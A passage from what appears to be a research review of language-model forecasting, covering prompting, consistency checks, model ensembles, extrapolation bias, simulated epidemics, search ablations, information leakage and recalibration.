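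The gain from "Step-Back" came from a closer match between forecasts and outcomes. It cannot have come from correcting bias, because the average forecast barely changed. The prompt about 100 similar cases may have helped by correcting bias, but how much depends on the share of questions that resolved Yes. If 20% did, the lower average forecast explains about 0.012 of the 0.019 improvement, but if 40% did, it explains only 0.002.

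A second experiment tested 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but none of the prompts helped reliably. One prompt, written by superforecasters, asked for odds under several conditions and worsened the score by 0.023. The average forecast was 0.50 with this prompt and 0.384 with one that combined two questions about base rates, so wording can evidently move a model's average forecast by more than ten percentage points.

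### Questions with a logical link

The probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1. If a model gives 0.6 to both, at least one forecast is wrong, and this is clear before the outcome is known. If the two forecasts add up to 1 + *d*, subtracting *d*/2 from each lowers their average Brier score by exactly *d*²/4, whichever way the question resolves. For 0.6 and 0.6, that is an improvement of 0.01.

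In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into a test with ten logical rules, building on a 2023 proposal by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. Under one rule, if event A implies event B, A cannot be more likely than B. Under another, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both.

One measure of inconsistency between forecasts is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 scores 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are just as far from adding up to 1 but score nearly 0.06, because a small change near 0 or 1 alters the odds much more. OpenAI's o1-mini scored at least 0.01 on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions drawn from forecasting platforms and on 56% of the paraphrased pairs. These rates include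 run-to-run variation as well as the effect of wording.

More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. For the rule about A and B, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Violations of the negation rule predicted Brier scores poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and acknowledge that stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

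Adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to follow certain consistency rules made them more consistent on those rules, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. A forecaster with no knowledge of the questions can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 0.5 to all of them.

Checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent can expose some biases but not others. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 and a model tends to agree with whatever the question proposes. It might give 0.4 to the event and 0.8 to its opposite. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, which reveals the bias, and averaging 0.4 with 1 − 0.8 gives the correct 0.3. A model that overestimates change might instead give 0.4 to the event and 0.6 to its opposite. Its forecast for the event is just as wrong, but the two add up to 1, so only comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal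 the error.

### Averaging compared with enforcing consistency

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events, such as winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. GPT-5.1, with a search tool, then forecast each question separately.

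Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on earlier questions to produce a revised forecast. This "reconciler" read all the forecasts in a cluster, about seven on average, and the reasoning behind them. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and penalised large departures from the original forecasts. They compared the reconciler with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one of its parts. The table shows one error for pairs of opposites and another for sets of alternatives, both based on the squared difference between the total probability and 1.

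| Method | Brier score | Error on opposites | Error on alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1517 | 0.047 | 0.224 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | 0.011 | 0.176 |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | 0.1474 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | 0.1577 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained reconciler | 0.1375 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Reconciler without the reward for consistency | 0.1370 | 0.022 | 0.075 |
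| Reconciler without the written reasoning | 0.1476 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Reconciler given ten runs of the same question | 0.1382 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0100. By the formula above, this improvement should be nine tenths of the variance between runs, so the variance would be about 0.011, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Averaging more runs would then lower the score to about 0.141 at best. These estimates assume that the single run was typical of the ten.

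By the same calculation, about 85% of the error on opposites was variation between runs, since averaging cut that error by 76%. For alternatives, averaging removed only 21% of the error, and even with unlimited runs the totals would typically miss 100% by about 40 percentage points. The model repeats this mistake from run to run, much like the Metaculus bots whose totals often exceeded 150%.

Making the forecasts perfectly consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs. The method used the "nearest consistent forecasts", which satisfy every rule with the smallest total squared change. Yuan and colleagues explain the smaller gain with an example in which a model gives a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are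 0.40 and 0.30, the adjustment improves the second forecast but makes the first, which was correct, less accurate.

The total squared error still falls in this example, from 0.040 to 0.025. This adjustment cannot worsen the total Brier score of a cluster, because the outcomes always satisfy the same rules. But the user usually cares about one question in the cluster, and the forecast for that question may get worse.

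Averaging forecasts across different wordings may not improve accuracy if the new wording produces worse forecasts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.1517 on the original questions and a worse 0.1765 on their opposites, although both sets concern the same events. Averaging each original forecast with the one implied by its opposite would have scored about 0.152, no better than using the original wording alone, because the gain from cancelling errors would only have offset the loss from including the worse forecasts.

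The reconciler had the best combination of accuracy and consistency, and its Brier score was 9.3% better than that of a single run. But its advantage over the average of ten runs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), and the ablations suggest that its accuracy did not come from consistency. It was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, and it did nearly as well when it read ten runs of the same question instead of related questions. Removing the written reasoning eliminated most of the gain.

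The reasoning may have helped the reconciler combine facts from different runs, which would add information. It may also have helped the reconciler discount bad arguments, which would reduce noise. Training on outcomes could also have corrected a bias. The Brier scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

In a newer test of prompting from the experiment, GPT-5.1 made its forecasts consistent when instructed to, but its Brier score worsened by 4%. That prompt left out the reasoning. A different prompt that included the reasoning improved the score to 0.1428 but removed few of the inconsistencies. The evidence seems to have helped the model more than the consistency rules did.

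### Combining different models

When one model makes the same error every time, a different model may not make it. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) combined forecasts from twelve models without search access, and the result was about as accurate as the forecasts of a human crowd.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best five-place ensemble, using 113 questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The best combination gave two places to a model trained for forecasting and one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 0.5 would score 0 and perfect foresight would score 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the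 other leading models.

These figures are tentative because the study used the same questions to score 101 combinations and to choose the best one, and it gives no confidence intervals. They also show little about the effect of extra runs of one model. Each model entered the calculation as the average of three runs, however many places it had in a combination, so an additional place gave it more weight without further reducing its noise.

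Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They used past ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, in 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. They combined the models' forecasts in a weighted sum, with weights learned on half of the questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best single model. Larger ensembles did little better, succeeding in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five.

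The weights did not have to add up to 1, so this method could also correct a bias. In one comparison, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.59 and Llama 3 70B with a weight of 0.07. If both models forecast 0.6, the combined forecast is only 0.40. The pair scored 0.141, compared with 0.168 for the best single model. But nearly all of the combined forecast came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scaled down by about 40%, so the method seems to haveVcorrected a lean towards Yes more than it cancelled the two models' errors.

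A simple average cannot rescale forecasts in this way. It produced a successful pair in 8 groups, and only 6% of all pairs succeeded with simple averaging, compared with 28% with the learned weights. Peng and colleagues also chose the winning pairs by their results on the test questions, from up to 136 pairs per group, so some probably won by luck.

Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately to check whether rescaling explained the results. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest original model in 7 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. They conclude that combining models adds something beyond recalibration. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the pairs because each group has many more pairs than single models to choose the best from. Recalibrating one weaker model succeeded in almost as many groups as averaging two.

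## Forecasting artificial processes with known odds

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot show how far its average forecast is from the true probability, which nobody knows for a real event. Researchers can know the true probability if they generate the events themselves, as Satopää and colleagues did with prisoner's dilemma bots to test human forecasters.

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and a model forecasts 0.6, the model's expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than the best possible. An experimenter who knows the odds can calculate this loss from one question, as (0.6 − 0.5)². With real events, whose odds are unknown, a researcher would need about 400 independent questions before the estimated loss reached twice its standard error.

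### A series with a known best forecast

In an autoregressive process, each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a random shock:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + shock

The fraction φ is the persistence. At φ = 0, past values don't help predict future ones, and at φ = 1 the series is a random walk, whose best forecast is always the latest value.

Suppose a series has persistence φ = 0.6 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. If it starts at 50 and the next two shocks are −10 and +38, the next two values are 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 and 0.6 × 20 + 38 = 50. The best forecasts of the two values after that are 0.6 × 50 = 30 and 0.6 × 30 = 18. Someone who thinks the persistence is 0.8 would forecast 40 and 32 instead. They would also give a probability of 0.50 that the next value will exceed 40, when the true probability is 0.31.

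Economists call this mistake extrapolation bias. This is the wider sense of "bias", because the errors after high values and after low values cancel.

### Errors and revisions

One test for over-extrapolation compares two forecasts of the same value, made one step apart. The change from the first to the second is called the revision. In the example, a forecaster with the right persistence would have predicted 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 before seeing the latest value and 30 afterwards, a revision of +22.8. The remaining error depends only on the next shock, so it is unrelated to the revision. The forecaster who believes the persistence is 0.8 would have moved from 12.8 to 40, and the next value will be 10 below that second forecast on average.

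A researcher regresses errors (outcome minus forecast) on revisions. A slope of zero means the revisions were about right, and a negative slope means they were too large. For a forecaster who believes a value is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, the slope is −0.19.

Noise also makes the slope negative, because noise that raises the latest forecast also raises the revision and lowers the error. A forecaster who uses the correct φ of 0.6, but adds noise with a standard deviation of about 6.7 to every forecast, would have the same slope of −0.19. Regressing the forecasts on the latest value separates the two cases. The slope of that regression is the persistence the forecasts imply, and noise does not change it on average.

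### Larger models and longer horizons

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used this second regression in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They showed the models graphs of 40 past values and asked for forecasts over five rounds, with 100 simulated series for each of six levels of persistence. The design comes from an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, whose human participants overestimated persistence, especially when it was low.

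GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly rational forecasts one step ahead. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made the mistake people make. The larger models also made this mistake when forecasting five steps ahead.

The five-step result may look worse than it is. The best five-step forecast is φ⁵ times the latest value, so Bini and colleagues took the fifth root of the slope to get the perceived persistence. If φ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 0.016. A model that forecast 1.5 would have a perceived persistence of about 0.5, although its error would be tiny compared with shocks of 20.

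In another version, the researchers gave the larger models the equation behind the series and told them that φ was between 0 and 1. The models' one-step forecasts became more biased, whereas the same information had made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload but did not test this. These models are all old now, so the comparison between sizes may not hold for current ones.

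### Warnings and fine-tuning

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the same kind of series as numbers and asked it to predict the changes. The paper tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model it was a sophisticated rational investor, and the other defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it.

They also fine-tuned the model, training it further on about 30,000 examples from 128 series at each level of persistence. The training target was the best possible forecast rather than the value that followed, which depends partly on chance. The table gives the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions.

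| Persistence | Base model | "Rational investor" | Warning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The investor prompt did not help. The warning roughly halved the slope at high persistence but barely changed it at zero persistence, where following the latest value does the most harm. After fine-tuning, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

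Gao and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as overreaction, but noise could explain part of them. At zero persistence, the slope depends only on how much the one-step and two-step forecasts vary and how correlated they are. The base model's forecasts had standard deviations of 18.9 one step ahead and 21.2 two steps ahead. If the two were uncorrelated, the slope would be −0.44 regardless of what caused the variation. The model ran at a temperature of zero, so little of the variation came from differences between runs, but the model could still have been responding to irrelevant details of each series.

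Whatever the cause, the one-step forecasts improved greatly. At zero persistence the best forecast is always 0, and fine-tuning cut the standard deviation of the model's forecasts from 18.9 to 4.0. That lowers the expected squared error from about 757 to 416, of which 400 is irreducible. A careful statistician's forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the persistence had to be estimated from 40 values, so little further improvement was possible. The two-step forecasts improved less, and their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, further from the correct value of 0.

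Gao and colleagues then tested the method on real data, using monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500 share index. They fine-tuned the original model again, on returns from 2001 to 2011, so the test does not show whether lessons from artificial series transfer to real ones. In the test period, 2016 to 2024, each extra percentage point of return in the previous month raised the base model's forecast by 0.39 points. The effect was 0.23 points with the warning and −0.12 after fine-tuning. Actual returns also tended to reverse, but only by about 0.05 points.

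Fine-tuning therefore overcorrected, and it also introduced an ordinary bias. The actual returns and the base model's forecasts both averaged 1.1% a month, but the fine-tuned forecasts averaged 2.9%. The fine-tuned forecasts were probably still more accurate overall, because they varied only half as much as the base model's and neither set of forecasts correlated much with the actual returns.

### Epidemics and the upper tail

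Autoregressive series with a persistence below 1 fall back towards their average, whereas epidemics grow faster and faster until something stops them. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, simulated 50 epidemics in which a public health measure eventually cut transmission by 30% to 70%. Models saw the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast daily infections up to 210 days ahead. They gave five quantiles, such as the 90th percentile, which the outcome should stay below nine times in ten.

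More capable models were less accurate on series whose growth accelerated before a drop. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62. It was +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, so the drop alone does not explain the lower accuracy. The more capable models raised their upper quantiles to follow the accelerating growth but hardly changed their lower quantiles.

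Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after training to follow instructions. With this training, the median error on the epidemics at 210 days rose from 190 to 230 in the smaller model and from 680 to 23,000 in the larger one. Some forecasts were far above the simulated population, which was at most a million, but nothing in the models' input indicated that the numbers counted people.

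A yes-or-no question can miss this failure. Suppose two models each gave a probability of 0.2 to more than 500 infections, and there turned out to be 100. Both get a Brier score of 0.04, even if one put its 90th percentile at 1,000 and the other at a million. Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The second model gave at least a 10% chance to exceeding each threshold between 100 and a million, which adds at least 0.01 per threshold, or about 10,000 in total. The first model's penalties mostly stop near 1,000.

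The two scores also gave different rankings on real data. On 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons in American states, more capable models had worse CRPS at 16 weeks, but better Brier scores at every threshold tested between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes. The more capable models were therefore the better choice for estimating probabilities on ordinary yes-or-no questions.

In the measles forecasts at 16 weeks, the upper quantiles were usually too low. Only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%. Merrill and colleagues blame the poor CRPS on the "more common" cases in which outcomes stayed low, but such cases were a minority in the measles data, so a few enormous overshoots must have outweighed many smaller undershoots.

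Every artificial epidemic included an intervention that the models had no warning of, and each forecast was scored against a single continuation. The experiment shows how much error comes from expecting growth to continue when it always breaks, but it does not compare the models with the best forecast possible from the 60 numbers alone.

### Replaying the same world

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) came closer to known odds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused a simulation, wrote a report on its state for the models, and then continued the simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 300 continuations, its probability was about 0.3. They tested 24 models on a city-building game, a strategy game called FreeCiv and a disease simulator.

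This time, more capable models made better epidemic forecasts, with correlations of 0.75 without vaccination and 0.67 with it. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the newer test described the disease, disclosed any vaccination, used a population of 5,000 and required forecasts only 20 to 40 days ahead, which made a runaway forecast much less likely. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report, so the other 17 had the facts they needed but did not make full use of them.

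In the city game, every model overestimated rare events. Their true probability averaged 0.015, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. But the researchers had selected the questions by their true probability, using details of the simulation that the models could not see. This selection would make even a faultless forecaster look biased. In the two-toss game, a player who knows the result of neither toss is right to forecast 0.25. In games where the first toss was tails, the true probability is 0, so someone who examined only those games would find the forecast always too high.

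Some of the overestimation came from how the researchers asked the questions. Eight models overestimated the probability of rare events by 0.151 on average when asked one question per prompt, and by 0.072 when asked fifty. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the questions asked singly with exactly 0.65, a number from the example in the instructions. Asking in batches does not always improve forecasts, however. In FreeCiv, forecasts for likelier events were already too low, and they were even lower with batching.

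Lee and colleagues also revealed a fact about the future of a FreeCiv game and asked the same question again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, across all the questions, their forecasts became no more accurate on average. The misjudged changes were mostly not random drift, because forecasts moved by only 0.027 when the researchers said there was no news, compared with 0.187 after a fact.

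### From number series to news events

When a model forecasts a number series, nearly all the relevant evidence is in the prompt. This isolates the model's judgment but leaves out finding and reading news, where much of the error in ordinary forecasting may arise. A news forecaster also knows what the numbers mean. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy went from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the country did not help with hyperinflation, although models nearly always knew of these crises when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

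At least one error, setting the 75th percentile too low, appears in both settings. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. For measles cases 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82%, and telling the models that the numbers were measles cases did not fix the error. A model with this error would underestimate the probability that, for example, cases will pass a high threshold by spring.

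Rankings of models are weaker evidence of a link. Scores in the simulated worlds correlate at 0.90 with Metaculus's ranking of models, but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Scores on an earlier version of the benchmark, by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) and also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions from data series. Better models tend to do better at everything, and once Lee and colleagues allowed for general capability, none of the newer correlations was clearly different from zero.

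Lee and colleagues suggest training models on artificial processes because simulations can supply unlimited questions with known odds, while a model trained on real events has to learn from one outcome per question. They have not yet tested whether the improvement would carry over to real events. The direct test would be to train a model this way and then score it on news questions.

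## Adding and removing parts of a forecasting system

A developer can measure what each part of a forecasting system contributes by running the system with and without it, even though nobody knows the true odds of a real news event. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. Search should supply missing information, averaging several runs should remove noise, and recalibration should correct hedging or a lean in one direction.

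However, each part can affect more than the kind of error it is meant to reduce. A search may turn up an irrelevant article, which adds noise, or a record of past cases, which corrects a bias. Runs that search separately find different facts, so averaging their forecasts pools information as well as cancelling noise. The parts' effects also overlap, so the measured value of each part depends on which others are already in place.

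*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against an event and revises it after every search. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, adding this summary to Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the average standard deviation between runs from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The Brier score of five averaged runs fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. Even without the summary, averaging five runs removes most of the noise. A standard deviation of 9.4 points is a variance of about 0.009, and averaging cuts that to less than 0.002, which is small compared with the 0.020 improvement. A few very unstable questions could raise this estimate, but most of the gain probably came from something other than lower noise, such as better searches. Murphy suspects this but could not test it. The summary did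 not help GPT-5.4.

### The AIA Forecaster, part by part

Alur and colleagues, who work for the investment firm Bridgewater, published the most complete set of ablations for their AIA Forecaster. The system combines ten search agents, a supervisor and a recalibration formula. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly, because the researchers do not name the two search services they compared and the system uses an in-house news collection. The table shows the scores on 498 ForecastBench questions, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

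| System | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Search, ten runs and a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with recalibration | 0.1076 |

Alur and colleagues tested the effect of search with only the supervisor and the recalibration switched off, and search improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. They also compared two ways of searching. In the simpler one, the model writes three queries in advance and then reads the results. In the other, which they call agentic, the model chooses each query after reading what the previous ones found. With the weaker search service, the simple method scored 0.1217 and the agentic one 0.1182. With the better service, the scores were 0.1174 and 0.1140. Agentic search therefore improved the score by about 0.003 with either service, and the better service improved it by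 about 0.004 with either method.

The simple search method with the weaker search service did little better than no search, which may explain why earlier researchers found no benefit. Karger and colleagues, who created ForecastBench, got their best result in 2024 without search, and Schoenegger and colleagues found no evidence that internet access helped.

Alur and colleagues offer a second explanation, that earlier systems often had the market price in the prompt. A price already reflects the news, so search would have less to add. They tested this on the 76 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

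| | No search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Without the price, search improved the score by 0.031, from 0.116 to 0.085. Providing the price instead of search achieved 42% of that improvement, so the price does substitute for some of the missing news. But search still improved the score by 0.028 when the price was provided, so seeing the price hardly reduced the value of searching. Poor search is the better explanation of the earlier results, although 76 questions is a small sample.

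The model with the price and no search also did worse than the price alone, which scored 0.096. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that when models could see prices, all of them, from Claude Opus 4.5 to a much smaller model with no forecasting training, converged on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. A test with visible prices may therefore measure copying more than forecasting, so *Do Your Own Research* hides the prices.

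Alur and colleagues also ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, while the market scored 0.1111. Missing information alone cannot explain a score of 0.3609, because a forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by always answering 0.5. The model must have been confidently wrong, presumably because it relied on facts that were more than a year old. Search therefore corrected overconfidence as well as supplying news. Recent news matters more than usual when a market is about to close, so search would probably help less on other questions.

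More searching does not always improve forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two versions of a GPT-5.4 agent on 37 Polymarket events. One searched freely and then built a quantitative model of the event, while the other built the model first and then searched for the numbers it needed. The second version averaged 11.7 searches, compared with 23.9 for the first, and scored 0.0802, compared with 0.0882 (lower is better). The free searches collected more redundant and irrelevant material. With so few events, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

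### When news makes a forecast worse

Karkar and Chopra repeated their 150-question test after giving each model up to ten news snippets per question, all from before the question was created. Accuracy changed a lot in some subjects. GPT-4.1 went from 40% to 68% correct on finance, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so that fall amounts to seven answers.

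With the news added, GPT-5 answered five more questions correctly across all 150, while the other three models each answered three to six fewer correctly. The news therefore had almost no overall effect, as one would expect when a model is given a fixed set of snippets and cannot follow them up.

Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and describe three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

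- **Recency:** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model first answered No because little time remained for a rise. After reading headlines about record highs, it answered Yes.
- **Rumour:** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered No with a confidence of 0.85. It switched to Yes after reading reports that such tariffs were likely, although the question required them to be in force.
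- **Shifted definitions:** Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it then forecast the wrong event.

These cases show how news can mislead a model but not how often it does. They also involve different kinds of error. Confusing two organisations with the same name adds noise, because it could push a forecast either way. Trusting headlines too much could become a bias if the press mostly reports that something is about to happen, because the model would then overestimate the chance of change on many questions.

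A model can also become overconfident by revising its forecast without any news. *FutureSim* (2026) replayed past news day by day and let GPT-5.5 update its forecasts. When the researchers stopped adding articles after the first day, the model kept updating and grew more confident each time, until its forecasts were worse than the reference forecast. In another version, the model forecast each question separately on the day before it resolved. It had better information and picked the right outcome much more often, but its probability score did not improve because it spread its probabilities badly over the possible outcomes.

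### Leakage as false information

Researchers usually test search on events that have already happened, so a search can return the answer. In the BIN model, a leaked outcome counts as information because it makes forecasts vary with outcomes, but nobody forecasting a real future event could have it. Leaks also make search look more useful than it is in an ablation, because only the version with search can find leaked articles.

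Date limits on searches do not fully prevent this. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for news about the company Tapestry from before 21 July 2024, and the response gave its share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an older web page. A similar search about a chess player returned the latest version of a Wikipedia article, including results from months after the limit.

To estimate how common such leaks were, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search responses and then checked 502 responses by hand. They found real leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged responses and 9 of the 421 unflagged ones. They conclude that about 1.65% of all 4,411 responses leaked.

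That estimate is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the calculation gives too little weight to leaks that the model failed to flag. Applying the two leak rates to the actual numbers of flagged and unflagged responses gives about 3%.

Removing every flagged response only changed the system's Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This check cannot detect the effect of unflagged leaks, so the live markets are better evidence that search helps. Leakage mattered much more with another model, OpenAI's OSS-120b. On 1,610 harder market questions, it scored 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106, but leaks in 17% of its news queries affected 57% of the questions.

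Filtering out leaks can also remove harmless search results. Murphy combined date limits with a language model that screened each result, and a second model later checked the screening. By the second model's count, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but threw away 577 harmless results, 30% of all the harmless ones. A strict filter therefore leaves the system with less information, so a test on past events could underestimate how well the same system would do live. The leaks that got through were only 1.5% of the results the agent saw, but they turned up on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web.

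The outcome may also be in the model's training text. Economists who test models on past data often tell them to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 follow this instruction. They gave each model the current US interest rate, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the true date of the figures, such as November 2008, and the other dated the same figures early 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge from three years before the true date onward. A model that followed this instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases.

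Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates, and all three models failed. The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With the 2008 date, the models treated the figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. With the 2030 date, they put more weight on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no real events from the forbidden period, so reading them would often not have revealed the problem.

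The test shows that the models ignored the instruction, but it doesn't show that they used their knowledge of the outcome. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known that a crisis was under way, and this alone could have separated the two sets of forecasts. The models might also react to the date itself, but when Eliseev and Seleznev tried various future dates, they usually found much smaller differences. Zehan Li and colleagues similarly concluded in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites, that telling a model to forget later events does not reproduce real ignorance of them.

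*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* found both kinds of leak in forecasts of whether 675 cancer trials would be completed. The leak in the data came from the registry's enrolment figure, which looks like part of a trial's design but, for a trial that stopped early, is the number of patients enrolled by then. Dividing that figure by the planned enrolment gave an AUC of 0.755 without any forecasting. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial ranks above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Planned enrolment alone, which is known in advance, gave 0.455.

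The other leak came from the models' memory. When given a trial's design without its title or enrolment, the models returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. They forecast almost as well from the registry number and title alone as from the full design.

A fairer test used 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Without the enrolment figure, GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.844 on the older trials to 0.647 on these, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.899 to 0.722, although Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 of them. These trials may have been harder to forecast, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Claude led GPT-5.5 by 0.01 on the 93 trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen, and by 0.24 on the 43 whose outcomes neither could have seen. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been larger on the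 93. But only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped, so the 0.24 lead is very uncertain.

### More runs and a supervisor

In the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs, as expected from the arithmetic of averaging. By the same arithmetic, runs beyond the tenth could improve the score by less than 0.0005 in total. The median did about as well as the mean.

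Averaging can also dilute information that few of the forecasts reflect. Murphy's agent forecast five times whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Only one run found that the site used static map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand, and it lowered its forecast from 0.65 to 0.28. The average of the five forecasts was 0.57, and the site did not make the change.

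A supervisor model that reads all the runs could in principle recognise the one that matters. Alur and colleagues first asked the supervisor to read the ten forecasts and write a better one. Its forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. They then had the supervisor run its own searches and state its confidence in its revised forecast. The system used the revision only when that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the average. This version scored 0.1125.

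The successful supervisor can therefore add information through its searches as well as reduce noise. But its advantage over the average is only 0.0015, and other figures make that advantage doubtful. Alur and colleagues give the score of a single run as 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. That difference of 0.0017 is larger than the supervisor's advantage, and apparently comes from luck in which runs they drew. They also appear to give 0.1076 for both the complete system and the recalibrated plain average. If both figures are right, the supervisor did not improve the score after recalibration. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a similar supervisor did worse than the average.

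Averaging across models can also fail. On the cancer trials, the average of all four models ranked the trials worse than Claude alone, with an AUC 0.039 lower. Repeated runs of a weak model can vary so much that a comparison based on one run is unreliable. DeepSeek's AUC ranged from 0.723 to 0.798 across six runs on the same 150 trials.

### Recalibration and Platt scaling

The last step in the AIA Forecaster changes each forecast *p* to

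*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This is a form of Platt scaling. The correction pushes forecasts away from 0.5 when the exponent *a* is above 1 and pulls them towards 0.5 when it is below 1. Alur and colleagues use *a* = √3, about 1.73, which comes from theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts.

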